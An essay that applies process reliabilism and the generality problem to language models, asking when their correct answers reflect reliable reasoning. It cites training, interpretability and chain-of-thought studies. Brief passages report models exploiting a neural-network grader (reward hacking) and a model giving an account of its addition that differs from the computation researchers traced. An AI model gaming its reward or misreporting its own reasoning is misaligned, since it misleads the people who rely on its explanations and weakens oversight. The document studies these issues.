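# Whether a Language Model's Correct Answers Come from Reliable Reasoning

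## Why a correct answer does not show how it was reached

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. People mostly judge such a model by the percentage of questions it answers correctly on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known solutions. This percentage does not show how the model reached its correct answers. It may have made a sound inference, reproduced an item from its training text, taken a shortcut or been lucky. Telling these apart is partly a problem of experimental method and partly one of epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief. The most directly relevant theory in epistemology is process reliabilism, according to which a belief is justified when it is formed by a process that tends to produce true beliefs.

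Suppose that no fish are mammals and that all trout are fish. Can any trout be a mammal? The answer is no, and a model can reach it in at least four ways. It can derive the answer from the two premises. It can reproduce the answer because the same textbook exercise and its solution appeared many times in its training text. It can ignore both premises and rely on the fact that writing about trout never treats them as mammals. Or it can make two mistakes that cancel out. It could misread the first premise as "all fish are mammals", infer that all trout are mammals, and then answer "no" because it misread the question as asking whether any trout is *not* a mammal.

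A marking program compares "no" with the stored solution and awards the point all four times. The mark depends only on the final answer, so two runs that reach the same answer by different reasoning earn the same mark. Adding more questions does not always reveal the difference. One model might derive every answer and make a mistake one time in ten, while another has memorised the answers to 80 of 100 questions and guesses yes or no on the other 20. Both should score about 90, the second by getting 80 right from memory and about 10 by guessing. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the first would still score about 90, but the second would score about 50.

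### How a model produces its answers

A language model first learns from text in pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it whenever it makes mistakes. When someone uses the model, it takes the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model produces lines of a proof, half-remembered quotations and guesses in this same way, and nothing in the finished text marks which of these it is.

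Written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, consists of the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. According to Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, it began in 2022 as a way of prompting models, which gave better answers to simple logic and arithmetic problems when users showed them worked examples or just asked them to think step by step. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers trained models to write such steps unprompted. The steps could help because everything the model has written becomes part of its input, so a result on the second line is available when the model writes the fifth, although the model may not use it.

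The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prints two systems' attempts at a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The system without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then justified this line by line, at one point claiming that a white cube looks dark in coffee. The reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly chose the coffee bean, but its reasoning contradicts itself at the decisive point. The system wrote that the pencil and the candle "seem to fit well" because height and drowning have little to do with either, which is a reason why they fit badly.

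Much of the training that made these systems good at mathematics takes no notice of such muddles. In reinforcement learning, developers reward some outputs and penalise others, and the model shifts towards what earned the reward. When the task has a checkable answer, the judge can be a simple program: Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, mentions unit tests and exact-match checks. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For its model R1-Zero the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, plus a bonus for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the algorithm gave each attempt a score relative to the group:

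advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the trout question are correct and get a reward of 1 each, and the other 12 are wrong and get 0. If all 16 use the tags properly, the bonus for doing so cancels out. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73. If the four correct attempts are the derivation, the recollection, the shortcut and the pair of cancelling errors, training strengthens all four equally on that question.

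DeepSeek deliberately chose to grade its model's final answers rather than its reasoning. Its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, and they had found that models learn to exploit a neural network that grades them. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Training on many varied questions seems likely to weed out methods that succeed by luck, since errors that cancel out on one question rarely keep doing so on others. It is much less likely to remove shortcuts, which persist as long as they work on the training questions.

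Rewarding only the final answer is common but no longer universal, and later work at the same company partly moved away from it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wrote that a model can reach a correct answer "through flawed logic or fortunate errors" and reported that models rewarded for final answers still often wrote invalid proofs. The team trained a second model to grade whole proofs 0, 0.5 or 1 and used its grades as the reward. *VeriLogic* (2026) also adds rewards for formal proofs that a checker accepts, though its checks do not cover every sentence of the ordinary-language reasoning.

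In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only its final answers. Accuracy generally rose, but on 19 of the 40 the written steps influenced the answer less than they had before training. On tasks where the steps had come to matter least, training the model to answer without written reasoning gave similar gains. The study shows that accuracy can rise while answers come to depend less on the written steps. Because models of this size are far less capable than the best ones, it leaves open how often this happens in stronger systems.

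### Process reliabilism

A person can also reach a correct answer by an unreliable method. In a 1948 example from Bertrand Russell, quoted in OpenStax's *Knowledge*, a man looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right. He forms a true belief about the time, but he would have formed a false one if he had looked an hour later. Russell denied that the man knows the time.

Russell's example concerns knowledge. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, asked what makes a belief justified. He considered several older proposals, on which a belief is justified if the believer cannot doubt it, if it is self-evident, or if it could not be held and be false. He argued that these proposals fail because none of them restricts what *causes* the belief. In one of his counterexamples, a man called Nelson believes a very complex mathematical truth. Such truths hold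 necessarily, so Nelson's belief could not have been false. It is still not justified, because he reached it through utterly confused reasoning.

Goldman then compared good causes of belief with bad ones. Perception, memory and good reasoning generally produce true beliefs, whereas wishful thinking, guesswork, hasty generalisation and confused reasoning produce false ones much of the time. He proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the process that causes it is, meaning how strongly that process tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Goldman declined to say how strong this tendency must be, but it need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. A true belief can also be unjustified if it came from an unreliable process such as guesswork.

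The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) illustrates reliabilism with a case very close to the trout question. Arthur justifiably believes two premises, and he also believes a conclusion that follows from them. But he reached that conclusion by confused reasoning that happened to lead to the right place. Someone who checked only his premises and his conclusion would find nothing wrong.

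A "process" in this theory is a procedure that turns inputs into outputs, and Goldman explicitly meant a type of process. A process token is one run of reasoning that produces one answer, while a process type is a kind of process to which many runs belong. (Engineers also call the word pieces in a model's text "tokens", which is an unrelated use.) Only a type can be right 80 percent of the time, because a single run, such as the one that answered "no" to the trout question, produces only one answer. Calling an answer reliably produced therefore means assigning its run to a type, but every run belongs to many types. For example, the man's glance was a case of reading a clock and also a case of reading a stopped clock. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between these types the generality problem.

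"Tendency" is also ambiguous. It can mean a frequency, the share of true results among the runs that actually occur, or a propensity, which also covers runs that would occur in circumstances that never arise. Goldman left this open because he thought people ordinarily expect the two to agree. They probably do agree when a person looks at goats on a hillside, but they can differ for a model that has memorised the answers to a thousand questions. If its users ask only those questions, its frequency of correct answers is perfect, while its propensity to answer questions of that kind correctly may be no better than chance.

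Good reasoning from false premises often leads to a false conclusion. Suppose someone reasons that no fish are mammals; all dolphins are fish; so no dolphins are mammals. This inference is as good as the one about trout, but its conclusion is false because its second premise is false. Goldman therefore separated belief-dependent processes, which take other beliefs as inputs, from belief-independent ones such as perception (at least in simple cases). Belief-dependent processes need only be conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of their outputs are true given that their inputs are true. A belief that comes from such a process is justified if the beliefs that went into it were themselves justified. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, shows why the input beliefs must be justified. A man who believes that the moon is made of cheese and that cats are better than dogs can join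 the two into one belief by a flawless rule, but the combined belief is no better justified than the two he started with.

On this account, memory is also belief-dependent, because it preserves an earlier belief. This makes recall a better process than it may sound. A model that reproduces a correct solution from its training text has used a process that works well whenever there is a correct solution to reproduce. But recall cannot answer a question whose solution was not in the training text.

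Goldman conceded in a footnote that a series of processes, each reliable but imperfect, may be very unreliable as a whole. If a model writes 20 reasoning steps, each independently has a 95 percent chance of being right, and one wrong step ruins the result, the chain succeeds about 36 percent of the time. A model that does much better than this on long problems must have more accurate steps, have some way of catching its errors, or reach answers that don't depend on every step it writes.

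### The dispute over written reasoning

Goldman held that a belief's justification depends on the process that caused it. People need not be able to state that justification, and a fluent account of some other process adds nothing to it. Much of the current argument about language models is over whether their written reasoning describes a process other than the one that produced their answers.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that written reasoning improves a model's accuracy, but that the text does not necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and that much of it isn't useful because it can be removed. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University goes further and compares the steps to mumbling, which can jog a person's memory whatever the words are. His laboratory replaced correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance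 on a formal reasoning task. It also found that a model trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones and still gave the correct solution. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that models use "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In a 2025 position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue that the name "reasoning trace" is misleading because it suggests that the steps are like a person's and show how the model works.

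Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of the critical literature. In 2025, Apple researchers reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses on certain puzzles. Bubeck told Quanta that the results were wrong and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. He said that the OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026 "is reasoning like a human would", and he invited doubters to read its chain of thought.

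He has a point about the models' age. Every researcher Quanta interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially those on smaller open models, may not apply to the newest systems. A 2025 model's failure on a puzzle does not show that its successors fail it too. But his reply is about accuracy, so it does not answer Mitchell's second point. A model can start solving the puzzles and still write steps that have little to do with how it solves them. Reading the full chain of thought would not settle this, and OpenAI released only a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw text private. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm either Kambhampati's hypothesis or Bubeck's description for the newest models.

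### Trust in the next answer

Bubeck considers it more productive to ask what the models can do than how they do it, and for some uses that is fair. Once a proof-checking program has accepted a proof, the theorem is proved, however the proof was produced. Mitchell makes a similar point about AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which works although nobody knows what statistical associations it relies on.

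Most answers come without such a check, and people accept them because earlier answers were good. *Grounds for trust* (2019), which applies Goldman's theory to computer simulations, states the assumption behind this, that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely, other things being equal, be reliable in a similar one. Because the assumption is about processes, a record of correct answers supports the next answer only if the same process produces it and is still reliable in the new case. For example, the four routes to "no" no longer all agree when the question is whether dolphins would be mammals if no fish were mammals and all dolphins were fish. Derivation still gives "no", but the shortcut through familiar facts gives "yes", because texts about dolphins call them mammals.

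*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) gives a higher-stakes example of the same problem, in which a system answers medical questions by looking up the answers in records. Anyone who describes the system as reliable at answering medical questions will be tempted to trust it with a question that requires a new measurement or an examination of the patient, which it can't answer by looking things up. A more careful description would name the records, tools and checks that its good results depended on.

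## Which type of process a single answer belongs to

Suppose a user asks a model to multiply 4,817 by 6,203 and it correctly answers 29,879,851. The process behind this answer can be classed as the model's output in general, which in this invented example is true 72 percent of the time, as its arithmetic, which is right 96 percent of the time, or as its multiplication of four-digit numbers, which is right 58 percent of the time. The score for arithmetic can be this much higher than the score for four-digit multiplication if such multiplications make up only 5 percent of the arithmetic questions and the model gets 98 percent of the others right (0.05 × 58 + 0.95 × 98 = 96). Anyone who wants a process to be right at least 90 percent of the time will therefore accept the answer as arithmetic but reject it as four-digit multiplication.

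### The generality problem

Philosophers usually discuss this difficulty in the form that Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, gave it. In their example a woman called Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. Her belief is plainly justified. Their argument that reliabilism does not yet imply this goes roughly as follows:

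1. According to process reliabilism, Smith's belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs.
2. That process was a particular series of events in her eyes and brain. It happened once and produced one belief.
3. Reliability is a tendency, so only something repeatable can have it, such as a type of process.
4. The series of events belongs to as many types as it has properties. It was a visual process, a use of leaf shape to classify a tree, and also a case of identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, because the window was in the way.
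5. These types differ widely in reliability. People recognise maples by their leaves quite well, and they generally do badly with trees that stand behind solid objects.
6. So reliabilism has no implications for Smith's belief until someone specifies which type has to be reliable.

Conee and Feldman call the type that counts "the relevant type", and they set three conditions on any rule for finding it. First, the rule must be principled. Otherwise, someone who already thinks that Smith's belief is justified can always describe the process as careful vision, and a critic can always bring up the obstruction. They compare this to claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then deciding which horses were suitable after seeing the results. Second, the rule must pick types whose reliability plausibly matches how well justified the beliefs are. Third, it must remain reliabilist in spirit.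 A theory with just two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", might give sensible verdicts, but they would depend on the evidence rather than on reliability. Conee and Feldman do not ask for a precise rule, since the facts about justification may themselves be vague.

The demand for a principle is also useful outside philosophy. A developer who quotes the 96 percent and a critic who quotes the 58 percent are both choosing a type after seeing the results, unless they can explain why their type is the right one for this answer.

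*How to Think about Reliability* (Alston 1995) quotes a 1985 passage in which Feldman describes two ways for a rule to fail. If the rule makes types too narrow, a type may have only one member, which makes it perfectly reliable if that belief is true and perfectly unreliable if it is false. Every true belief is then justified and every false one unjustified, so a lucky guess is as justified as a proof. Feldman called this the Single Case Problem, and "this model's reply to this prompt at 3.02 on Tuesday" is an example. If the rule makes types too broad, good and bad beliefs belong to the same type. For example, if every inference belongs to the type "inferring", a careful deduction and a hasty generalisation are equally justified. Feldman called this the No-Distinction Problem, and the type "this model's output" has it too.

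Everyday categories can still be too broad. Conee and Feldman point out that a hasty glance can give someone an excellent reason to believe there is a tree in the garden, but no good reason for a belief about exactly how many leaves it has. A more detailed category, such as "seeing a close, unobstructed object in bright sunlight and naming its species", still lumps together sober and drunk observers, and those who know the species with those who don't.

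Alston treated reliability as a propensity rather than a frequency, since an atlas can be reliable even if nobody ever opens it. A type with only one actual member therefore need not be 0 or 100 percent reliable. This helps with Smith's tree, but not much with arithmetic. Suppose a type is so narrow that every run in it multiplies 4,817 by 6,203 and answers 29,879,851. All those runs, actual or hypothetical, are correct, because the product of two numbers could not have been different. To be informative about a multiplication, a type has to include runs on other questions or with other answers.

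### Functions, statistics and ordinary judgement

Alston answered that the many types a run belongs to are not equally fundamental. A person is both a human being and a thing that weighs more than ten pounds, but only being human is fundamental to what the person is. Alston argued that when someone forms a belief, a particular psychological function is at work. This function, which he was also happy to call a habit or a mechanism, is a settled way of going from certain features of the input to a belief with a certain content. The function for recognising a maple may respond to the shape of the leaves and ignore the roughness of the bark. In deduction, the function is a principle of inference, and it may be a bad one. For example, some people regularly reason that rain would make the grass wet and the grass is wet, so it rained. The relevant type consists of all the runs of the function that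 was actually operating.

Conee and Feldman reply that many functions operate at once. Smith's response to this leaf shape is part of a broader disposition to believe "maple" on seeing similar shapes, which is part of a still broader disposition to sort trees into maples, oaks and elms. They compare this to a pot of water boiling at sea level, which is a case of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling, and of a liquid boiling, all of which are physically real. Likewise, when the model answers, it activates whatever maps this pair of numbers to its product, whatever maps four-digit pairs to products, and whatever maps arithmetic questions to answers.

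Alston sometimes suggested that the function is as specific as possible, which would at least pick out a single function. Conee and Feldman give a counterexample. Smith identifies an elm from its leaf because he knows what elm leaves look like. Jones believes for no reason that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on the leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. Both go from a feature that only elms have to the same true belief. Alston's proposal therefore counts both processes as perfectly reliable, even though Jones's method is the kind of nonsense that process reliabilism was meant to rule out.

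According to Kampa's *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, James Beebe drew on cognitive science in 2004 to propose that two runs can share a relevant type only if they solve the same type of information-processing problem, using the same procedure, in the same cognitive architecture. Many types still satisfy these conditions, since one can always narrow a type by adding a detail such as the day of the week. Beebe therefore used statistics to choose the broadest class of runs within which no further division changes the probability of a true result.

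Suppose that the model uses the same procedure to multiply all four-digit numbers and is right 58 percent of the time. It gets 90 percent right on the 36 of every 100 questions that have few digits to carry, and 40 percent right on the other 64. Beebe's rule requires dividing the runs by the amount of carrying, because this changes the probability of success, but does not require dividing them by the day of the week, which makes no difference. A good tester would do the same here.

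Dividing runs into those that give true results and those that give false ones always changes the probability of a true result. Dutant and Olsson's *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) proves that Beebe's rule either gives no determinate type or makes a process count as reliable exactly when its result is true. Banning types that mention the outcome doesn't solve the problem. "Occurring where there were maple trees a few seconds ago" doesn't mention whether Smith's belief is true, but it still raises the probability that it is.

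Kampa tries to repair the rule by allowing a narrower type only if it differs in the problem, the procedure or the architecture. If a procedure is right in three of five runs, the three successes no longer count as a type of their own, and all five runs belong to a type that is right 60 percent of the time. But Kampa also wants seeing a duck in fog to be a different type from seeing one in sunshine, so he says that the inputs differ and that a narrower set of inputs makes a narrower problem. This seems to bring back the old difficulty, because the pairs of numbers that the model multiplies correctly are also a narrower set of inputs. They would make a narrower problem, with a reliability of 100 percent. Kampa needs some limit on which sets of inputs count. Tolly's reply in *Episteme*, *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* (2019), argues that on one reading Kampa's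 types are far too narrow and that on the other the proposal leaves it unclear what reliabilism implies.

Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, starts instead from how people use the word "reliable". He argues that reliabilism does not need an explicit rule for choosing the type if people agree about reliability without one. He proposed an experiment in which two groups watch the same twenty or so film clips of people forming beliefs. One group judges whether each belief is justified, and the other judges whether the person acquired it in a reliable way. Olsson reads Conee and Feldman as predicting that judgments of reliability would vary widely, because nothing indicates which type to consider. He predicted that the two groups would largely agree. His evidence comes from research on categories, in which people shown a kitchen chair tend to think of it as a chair, rather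 than as furniture (which is uninformative) or as a kitchen chair (which adds little). Olsson expected people to settle on a natural level for processes too, and to describe someone like Smith simply as seeing a tree.

Olsson knew of no such experiment when he wrote, so this was a prediction. Even if it is correct, people can agree on a description of a process and still be wrong. Conee and Feldman give a good example, which they used against Mark Heller's related view that the context of a conversation determines the type. Jones sees Smith name a bird after a very brief glimpse in bad light and decides that Smith can't know what it is, but Smith recognised its song. A hundred observers could make the same mistake as Jones. Such shared mistakes are probably more likely with language models, because people's categories for reasoning come from watching other people. Nearly everyone who sees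 a model give the right product of two numbers will say that it multiplied them, whether it calculated the answer or had memorised it.

Bishop (2009) argues in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* that every plausible theory of justification needs a rule for choosing the type, so the lack of one can't count against reliabilism in particular. He does not offer a rule himself. In his main case, a doctor called Sandra has to judge whether a heart attack patient is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a short decision tree based on blood pressure, age and heart rhythm, because she knows it is more reliable than doctors' own judgement. Her conclusion is justified, partly because she knows she reached it by a reliable method. But her reasoning also belongs to countless other types, and any theory that accepts her justification, reliabilist or not, has to explain why "using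 the decision tree" is the type that matters.

The fact that Sandra chose that type does not make it the relevant one, as Bishop's example of Paula shows. Paula does a few thousand simple sums between noon and 4.55, then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends those beliefs by pointing out that they belong to the type "beliefs I formed between noon and five", nearly all of which are true.

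Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, responds to Bishop. *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* argues that evidentialism, the view that justification depends on a person's evidence, faces no parallel problem. Tolly (2017), in *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem*, defends Bishop's strategy. Whoever is right about evidentialism, when people trust a model because of its benchmark score, their trust, like Sandra's, depends on which type the next answer belongs to, even if they have never heard of reliabilism.

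### Lyons's answer: the algorithm and its parameters

None of these proposals has won general agreement, as PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, notes in its summary of the debate. The most detailed attempt to take the choice of type out of the philosopher's hands is by Jack Lyons. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, starts from the fact that there can be several ways of computing one function. A function is only a mapping from inputs to outputs. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing it, in which each step is itself a function. Lyons gives three algorithms for multiplication, which for 47 × 36 would work like this:

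- **Lookup table.** Find the entry for 47 and 36 in a very large stored table and read off 1,692.
- **Repeated addition.** Start from zero and add 47 thirty-six times.
- **Partial products.** Use the method that children learn at school. Multiply 47 by 6 to get 282, multiply 47 by 3 and shift the result one place to get 1,410, and add the two. Only the products of single digits come from a table.

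Repeated addition, partial products and a lookup table all give the same outputs if every step goes right and the table is complete. Otherwise, they fail on different problems. Suppose that each step goes right 99.9 percent of the time and that one wrong step ruins the answer. Multiplying 4,817 by 6,203 through repeated addition takes 6,203 steps, so the chance of a correct answer is about 0.2 percent. If partial products take some 40 steps, the chance is about 96 percent. A lookup table needs only one step, but it has no answer for a pair that isn't stored. So a correct product can come from either a reliable or an unreliable process.

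Lyons argues that psychologists already sort mental processes by algorithm. For example, they distinguish two ways of reading a word aloud: finding the whole word in a mental dictionary and converting its letters to sounds. But this sorting is too coarse for judging beliefs, because a person may use the same algorithm drunk and sober. Lyons therefore adds parameters, which are general psychological variables that systematically affect processing, such as attention, mood or the contrast of an image. He assigns two runs to the same relevant type if and only if they have the same complete algorithm and the same values of all the parameters. When several processes contribute to a belief, its type includes the algorithms and parameters of all of them.

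A rule like this could easily produce types with only one member, but Lyons prevents this in two ways. First, a variable counts as a parameter only if a psychological law describes its effect on the algorithm in question. Presumably no such law covers the day of the week, so it isn't a parameter. Second, which variables count depends on the algorithm. The size of the numbers affects how long repeated addition takes, while the number of digits matters for partial products, and neither matters for a lookup table.

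Someone could also split an algorithm too finely by its contents, calling recognising dogs one procedure and recognising cats another. Lyons replies that an algorithm must belong to a unitary mechanism, meaning one that can compute a function but has no part that could compute part of that function on its own. If no injury could destroy a person's ability to recognise dogs without also destroying their ability to recognise cats, the two abilities use the same algorithm.

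Lyons's best example is of someone who "multiplies" by adding. Asked for 2 × 2, this person adds 2 and 2 and gets 4. For non-negative whole numbers, the method works only for 2 × 2 and 0 × 0, so the answer is correct but unjustified. If the process type covered only that one question, the method would count as perfectly reliable. Lyons's type also covers all the method's failures, such as 3 × 3 = 6, so the method counts as unreliable, which is also the verdict needed in the elm story.

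Under the same rule, if a birdwatcher uses one algorithm, with the same parameter values, for all species but is much better with some than with others, all her identifications are equally justified. Michael Bishop and Klemens Kappel have told Lyons that this is the wrong answer. Lyons also imagines people who judge an argument valid when a quick mental search turns up no counterexample. If their search is generally reliable, a fallacy it fails to catch is as justified for them as a valid inference. Lyons accepts this because he thinks a good process can fail through bad luck. So even when a model "reasons reliably", a conclusion that is justified in his sense may rest on an invalid step.

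None of the three descriptions at the start of this section is a type by Lyons's standard. "This model's output" is far too broad. "Arithmetic" and "multiplication of four-digit numbers" are tasks, and a model might use different algorithms for the same task on different occasions. If it uses partial products, the number of digits is likely to be a parameter, and 58 percent is close to the relevant figure. If it has memorised some products and guesses the others, 58 percent is an average over two processes rather than the reliability of either one.

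A practical objection is that nobody can state the full algorithm behind most human beliefs, let alone its parameters. Lyons grants this but replies that a type can be determinate without being known. Conee and Feldman raised a deeper doubt about earlier appeals to psychology. The best explanation of a belief may be broad for one purpose and narrow for another, so science may not supply a single list of processes. This is hard to test in people, but researchers can at least examine and change the internal workings of a language model.

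### What researchers have found inside models

Interpretability research studies the computations inside a model. Arithmetic suits it well because the right answers are known and the candidate algorithms are easy to state. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues investigated whether several open models, including versions of Llama 3, solve short arithmetic problems by a general algorithm or by memory. They copied the activity of internal components from a run on one problem into a run on another and recorded which components changed the answer. A sparse set of neurons, the model's small computing units, affected the answer most.

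Each of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern and raised the probability of answers that fitted it. One might respond when an operand falls within a certain range, and another when the result does. The correct answer gets support from many patterns at once, and no single pattern determines it. Switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a problem reduced accuracy on it much more than switching off other neurons. The team concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of rules of thumb, rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

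Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) describes a more orderly computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum. The other worked like a small lookup table for final digits, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. The researchers traced the paths using a more readable substitute for parts of the model. They then checked them by suppressing or replacing the corresponding features in the model itself and seeing how the answer changed.

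The researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, not the one they had traced. They attributed the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain sums from text where people explain them but had to develop its own way of doing them. Anyone who believed the model's account would assign the answer to the wrong type of process. The difference matters for new questions because column addition works for numbers of any length if every carry is right, whereas combining a final digit with an estimate works only if the estimate is accurate to within about five.

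Models can also learn something much closer to a textbook algorithm. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai and colleagues studied a small model that had learned to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. Its training had begun with written steps and gradually removed them. They found that the model computed products of pairs of digits, stored them at earlier positions in the text, and retrieved them to compute later digits of the answer. Ordinary training on the same task had failed. So language models can multiply four-digit numbers using different algorithms, and which one a model uses can depend on how it learned the task.

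These studies cover short problems and models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. They show that correct arithmetic can come from quite different computations, but not which one a current model uses. They also concern answers that a model gives directly, without written steps or tools. A model that writes out the partial products or passes the question to a calculator program uses a different algorithm, even if the final number is the same.

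### Whether a set of heuristics is one algorithm

Lyons's rule requires a complete algorithm, and it isn't obvious that a bag of heuristics is one. The bag has no fixed order of steps, and different problems activate different neurons. If every combination of active heuristics counts as its own algorithm, then 36 + 59 and 47 + 12 may belong to different types, and the types become nearly as narrow as individual questions. If the whole bag counts as one algorithm, its reliability is its accuracy over everything it handles.

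The test of a unitary mechanism doesn't clearly settle which type of process an answer belongs to, even though interpretability researchers can apply it almost literally by switching off parts of a model. Removing some heuristics damages some answers far more than others, which suggests separate mechanisms. But no single heuristic can produce an answer without the others, which suggests one mechanism. Read strictly, the test would also split Lyons's lookup table into separate mechanisms, because deleting the entry for 7 × 8 leaves the entry for 6 × 9 intact, and half the table can still compute half of the function. Lyons plainly means a lookup table to be one algorithm, so the shared procedure of finding an entry and reading it off must be what unites it.

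The bag of heuristics is also one algorithm by that looser standard. Each neuron raises the probability of certain answers, and the model adds up the neurons' contributions in the same way for every problem. This reading also fits the purpose of reliabilism better. The model will draw on the same stock of heuristics for a new sum, so their overall record is relevant to that sum in a way that one correct answer to 36 + 59 is not.

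We can treat the bag of heuristics as one algorithm and still rate its answers differently. Lyons discusses a birdwatcher who has many sharply defined mental templates for birds like blue jays and a single vague one for crows. The number and sharpness of the templates are parameters of her algorithm, so the same algorithm can give her better justified beliefs about blue jays than about crows. Similarly, a model may have many precise heuristics for small numbers and a few rough ones for large numbers. The number and precision of the heuristics that apply to a problem would then be part of the process type.

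A tester usually won't know these values, but Lyons points out that one can often name factors that affect reliability without describing the whole process. For the multiplication of 4,817 by 6,203, the tester can vary the number of digits and the amount of carrying, allow or forbid written steps, and record the accuracy for each combination. A score for four-digit products with heavy carrying and no written steps is much better evidence about this answer than a score for arithmetic in general, though it still isn't the reliability of a known algorithm.

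## Sorting inferences by the content of their premises

Arithmetic questions have obvious features to sort them by, such as the number of digits and the amount of carrying. Most of what people ask a language model comes in sentences, and the natural way to sort inferences from sentences is by what the premises say. An inference type is a class of inferences that move from premises of a given kind to a conclusion in a given way. The kind of premise depends on its input content, which is what the premise says, regardless of its wording. "No fish are mammals" and "not a single fish is a mammal" have the same input content, while "no fish are birds" has different input content.

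Deriving the answer about trout and reaching it by the shortcut through familiar facts are different types of inference, even though the premises are the same. Two runs that use the same method can also be different types of inference if one starts from premises about fish and the other from premises about tax law. It is hard to decide when a difference in content should count as a difference in type.

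### How finely to sort

The argument "no fish are mammals; all trout are fish; so no trout are mammals" belongs to several classes. The broadest contains every argument with the logical form "no A are B; all C are A; so no C are B". A narrower class also limits the subject matter, for example to animals. The narrowest contains only this argument.

Logicians sort deductive inferences by form because form determines whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't determine how well a particular reasoner will handle the inference. Lyons treats "constructive dilemma" as the name of a task, like "multiplication", and adds that most psychologists don't think people deduce by applying formal rules. One leading account is that people build mental models of what the premises describe. If so, arguments of the same form could vary in difficulty depending on how easily people can picture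 their content, and a single success rate for the form would average over large differences.

The narrowest class is as uninformative as a type that contains only one multiplication, because it has a perfect record whenever the premises are true, even if the method ignores them.

### Pairing the content of a belief with its evidence

Some philosophers have nonetheless defended very narrow types. Comesaña, in *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?*, combines reliabilism with evidentialism. A belief's justification depends on the person's evidence, as evidentialists hold, but how good that evidence is depends on reliability. The relevant type always has the form "S's believing that p based on evidence e", where p is the proposition that the person S believes. If the evidence includes other beliefs, S must be justified in holding those as well. On one reading that Comesaña considers, the type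 is reliable if and only if

Pr(p | e) > r

Here Pr(p | e) is the probability that p is true given the evidence e, and r is a threshold between 0 and 1. The probability is objective, so it doesn't depend on what S thinks it is.

This approach works well for the example of Smith's maple tree. It leaves out the day of the week and the pane of glass, because neither is part of her belief or her evidence.

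The theory works much less well for logic and mathematics, where truths hold necessarily. The probability that a valid argument is valid is 1 whatever the evidence. By the theory's standard, then, a person who judges the argument valid because its conclusion sounds pleasant has a perfectly reliable belief, and so does Goldman's confused Nelson. Tolly raises this problem against Comesaña. It is particularly awkward for applying the theory to language models, since so many of the questions researchers use to test them have answers that are necessarily true.

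Contingent beliefs also raise a problem for Comesaña's theory. Wallbridge (2016), in *Solving the Current Generality Problem*, imagines Henry driving through a region that he knows is full of fake barns. Henry doesn't know that the fakes are all green and the real barns all red. He sees a red barn and believes that there is a red barn in the field. His exact evidence strongly indicates that this is true, so Comesaña's theory counts the belief as justified. Wallbridge thinks it is clearly unjustified, because Henry trusts anything that looks like a barn and would have been wrong about the green ones.

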